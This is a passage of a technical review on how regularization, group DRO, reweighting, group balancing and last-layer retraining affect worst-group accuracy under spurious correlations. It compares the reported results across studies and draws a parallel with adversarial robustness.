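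In ordinary training, regularization lowered the worst group's accuracy on both image tasks. A regularized network can't fit every example, so it fails to fit those that contribute least to the average loss. With early stopping on Waterbirds, the network classified only 7.1% of the worst group's *training* images correctly. With group DRO, the network loses some accuracy on common examples instead.

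The choice of regularizer mattered too. On MultiNLI, Sagawa and colleagues tried seven ℓ2 penalties between 0.01 and 10, and none improved worst-group accuracy. When they strengthened the penalty on the image tasks, they also lowered the learning rate by a factor of 100 on Waterbirds and 10 on CelebA to keep training stable. Part of the gain on these tasks could therefore come from the lower learning rate.

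Even strongly regularized networks had a larger gap between training and test accuracy on small groups than on large ones. On Waterbirds, the gap was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to the loss of a group with n examples. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the group of 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for a group of 3,498, so training fits the small group more closely. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

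### Why large models memorize the rare examples

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) varied model size in a follow-up, *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. They used reweighting, which divides each example's loss by its group's share of the data so that all groups count equally.

Larger models had lower average error but higher worst-group error. On CelebA, worst-group error was 25.6% for the narrowest ResNet-10 and over 60% for networks wide enough to fit all the training data. On Waterbirds, the researchers trained logistic regression on random combinations of a pretrained network's features. Worst-group error was 26.6% with 90 combinations and at least 42.4% with enough to fit the data.

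They then varied the ℓ2 penalty from 10⁻⁹ to 100 in models with 10,000 random features. Worst-group error was lowest with a penalty strong enough to prevent the model from fitting the training data perfectly, while average error was lowest with almost no penalty. In models too small to fit the data perfectly, the penalty had little effect on either error. This supports the idea that overparameterized models in particular need regularization for robustness, but here regularization clearly raised the average error.

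The proposed explanation is that training favours the solution that requires the least memorization. One of the study's artificial data sets has 3,000 training examples. A spurious feature predicts the label almost perfectly for 90% of them and wrongly for the other 300. A core feature, which reflects the true label in every group, is noisier and predicts the wrong label for about 16% of all examples, or 480. A model that relies on the spurious feature therefore has to memorize about 300 examples, and one that relies on the core feature about 480. Training favours the spurious feature, although it fails on the rare groups at test time. If the groups were equally large, the spurious feature would be wrong for 1,500 examples, and training would favour the core feature. Consistent with this, increasing model size no longer hurt the worst group in the simulations when the groups were balanced.

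Reweighting can't prevent this in a linear model that trains to convergence without a penalty. Such a model approaches the classifier with the largest minimum margin, which depends on where the training examples lie but not on the weight each one gets. With a penalty, the model no longer has to fit every example, so the example weights affect the result again.

### Balancing the data instead

Removing examples changes which solution requires the least memorization. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues cut every group to the size of the smallest, leaving 3.4% of the CelebA training images. A large network trained on these had an average error of 11.1% and a worst-group error of 15.1%. The best reweighted network, a small one trained on all the images, had an average error of 11.3% and a worst-group error of 25.6%. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that such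 balancing lowers the worst-group error of maximum-margin classifiers when the data have heavy tails (extreme values are fairly common).

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, measured how much each method depends on regularization. They tuned every method on the three data sets above and on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled toxic or not. They then allowed only settings with weight decay of 0.0001 and no early stopping. The figures are worst-group accuracies in percent, averaged over the four data sets:

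| Method | All settings | Weak regularization only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.5 | 64.1 |
| Reweighted groups | 78.4 | 66.4 |
| Group DRO | 80.5 | 70.2 |
| Groups cut to equal size | 78.8 | 77.3 |

Balancing the groups by removing examples makes regularization almost unnecessary and comes within 2 points of group DRO. It does much worse than group DRO on MultiNLI, reaching 68.9% compared with 78.0%. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that the spurious correlation there affects too few examples to justify discarding most of the data.

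Regularization also helped ordinary training in the experiments by Idrissi and colleagues, unlike in those by Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues. Idrissi's group chose the penalty and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which excludes settings that sacrifice the rare group. They don't report the matching changes in average accuracy, so the table doesn't show whether the worst group gained more than the average.

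Long training can cause a decline in worst-group accuracy that resembles robust overfitting. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) balanced the classes, but not the groups, by sampling the rarer class more often. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments then collapsed during training, and well-tuned early stopping appeared to limit the drop. They believe the network overfits the few examples of the rarer class because it trains on them so often.

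Their results on model size are more encouraging than those of the 2020 study. With suitable class balancing, larger pretrained networks generally had higher worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds and CelebA, that accuracy kept rising well beyond the size at which the networks fitted all the training data, so interpolation doesn't always harm the worst group.

### Retraining only the last layer

A network may fail on a rare group even though it has learned the right features. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks in the ordinary way, discarded the last layer, and fitted a new one on a small held-out set with equal groups. Accuracies are in percent:

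| Data | Average, before | Average, after | Worst group, before | Worst group, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 98.1 | 94.2 | 74.9 | 92.9 |
| CelebA | 95.3 | 91.3 | 46.9 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 82.8 | 82.1 | 65.9 | 74.7 |
| CivilComments | 92.1 | 87.2 | 55.6 | 70.1 |

These worst-group accuracies are close to those of group DRO, and the method needs neither early stopping nor strong regularization of the whole network. It does use an ℓ1 penalty on the new last layer, because the held-out set is small compared with the number of features.

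In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) used this method to test what regularization changes. On CelebA, a network trained without weight decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy of all the settings tested, about 5 points below the best, but it had the highest after last-layer retraining. Early stopping also made little difference after retraining. Both regularizers thus seem to help mainly by making the last layer rely less on spurious features, rather than by improving the features. On a satellite image dataset, however, weight decay did seem to improve the features.

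Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found that retraining helps mainly because of better group balance. It brought no improvement when the held-out groups were as unbalanced as the training groups. They had first suspected that gradient descent was finding a more robust maximum-margin classifier on the held-out data, but it approached that classifier extremely slowly. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that retraining can raise worst-group accuracy on medical data but leaves networks susceptible to spurious correlations.

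Regularization can still help when the groups differ in difficulty. In *STaR-DRO*, Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) trained language models to label messages between patients and clinicians, using a variant of group DRO that gives extra weight only to persistently hard groups. Stronger regularization lowered the validation loss in all nine groups. The hard groups gained most, with the highest group loss falling from 0.34 to 0.29 and the lowest from 0.22 to 0.21.

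### How far the parallel with adversarial attacks goes

The group and adversarial results share a mechanism. In Donhauser and colleagues' logistic regression, the unpenalized classifier put weight on irrelevant features to improve its smallest margins. In the group setting, a large model uses similar features to memorize the rare examples. A penalty lets both models leave some examples poorly fitted.

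Regularization affects average accuracy less than worst-group accuracy partly because the worst-off group is small. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training data, so a fall in their accuracy from 60% to 6.7% lowers the average by only 0.6 points. Group size can't explain the difference between adversarial robust error and standard error, because both cover the same test images.

Using spurious features can also raise average accuracy. A water background makes a waterbird more likely if the test data have the same mix of birds and backgrounds as the training data. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off in which relying on a spurious feature can lower the test loss on data like the training data. Average accuracy should therefore fall somewhat when regularization or balancing makes a model ignore the background.

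Worst-group and adversarial robustness also pose different training problems. Fitting every original example brings the worst group's training loss to zero, but it can leave a large loss on attacked versions of those examples. Adversarial training therefore still changes a network that fits its original data perfectly, while group DRO barely changes it. Robust overfitting can also begin long before a network fits its attacked training images.

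Finally, the groups are fixed subsets of real data, so researchers can count their members, balance them and measure accuracy on each directly, although the estimate is noisy for a small group. An attacker, by contrast, can alter any image, and the most harmful perturbation changes as the network learns, so there is no fixed set of rare examples to balance.
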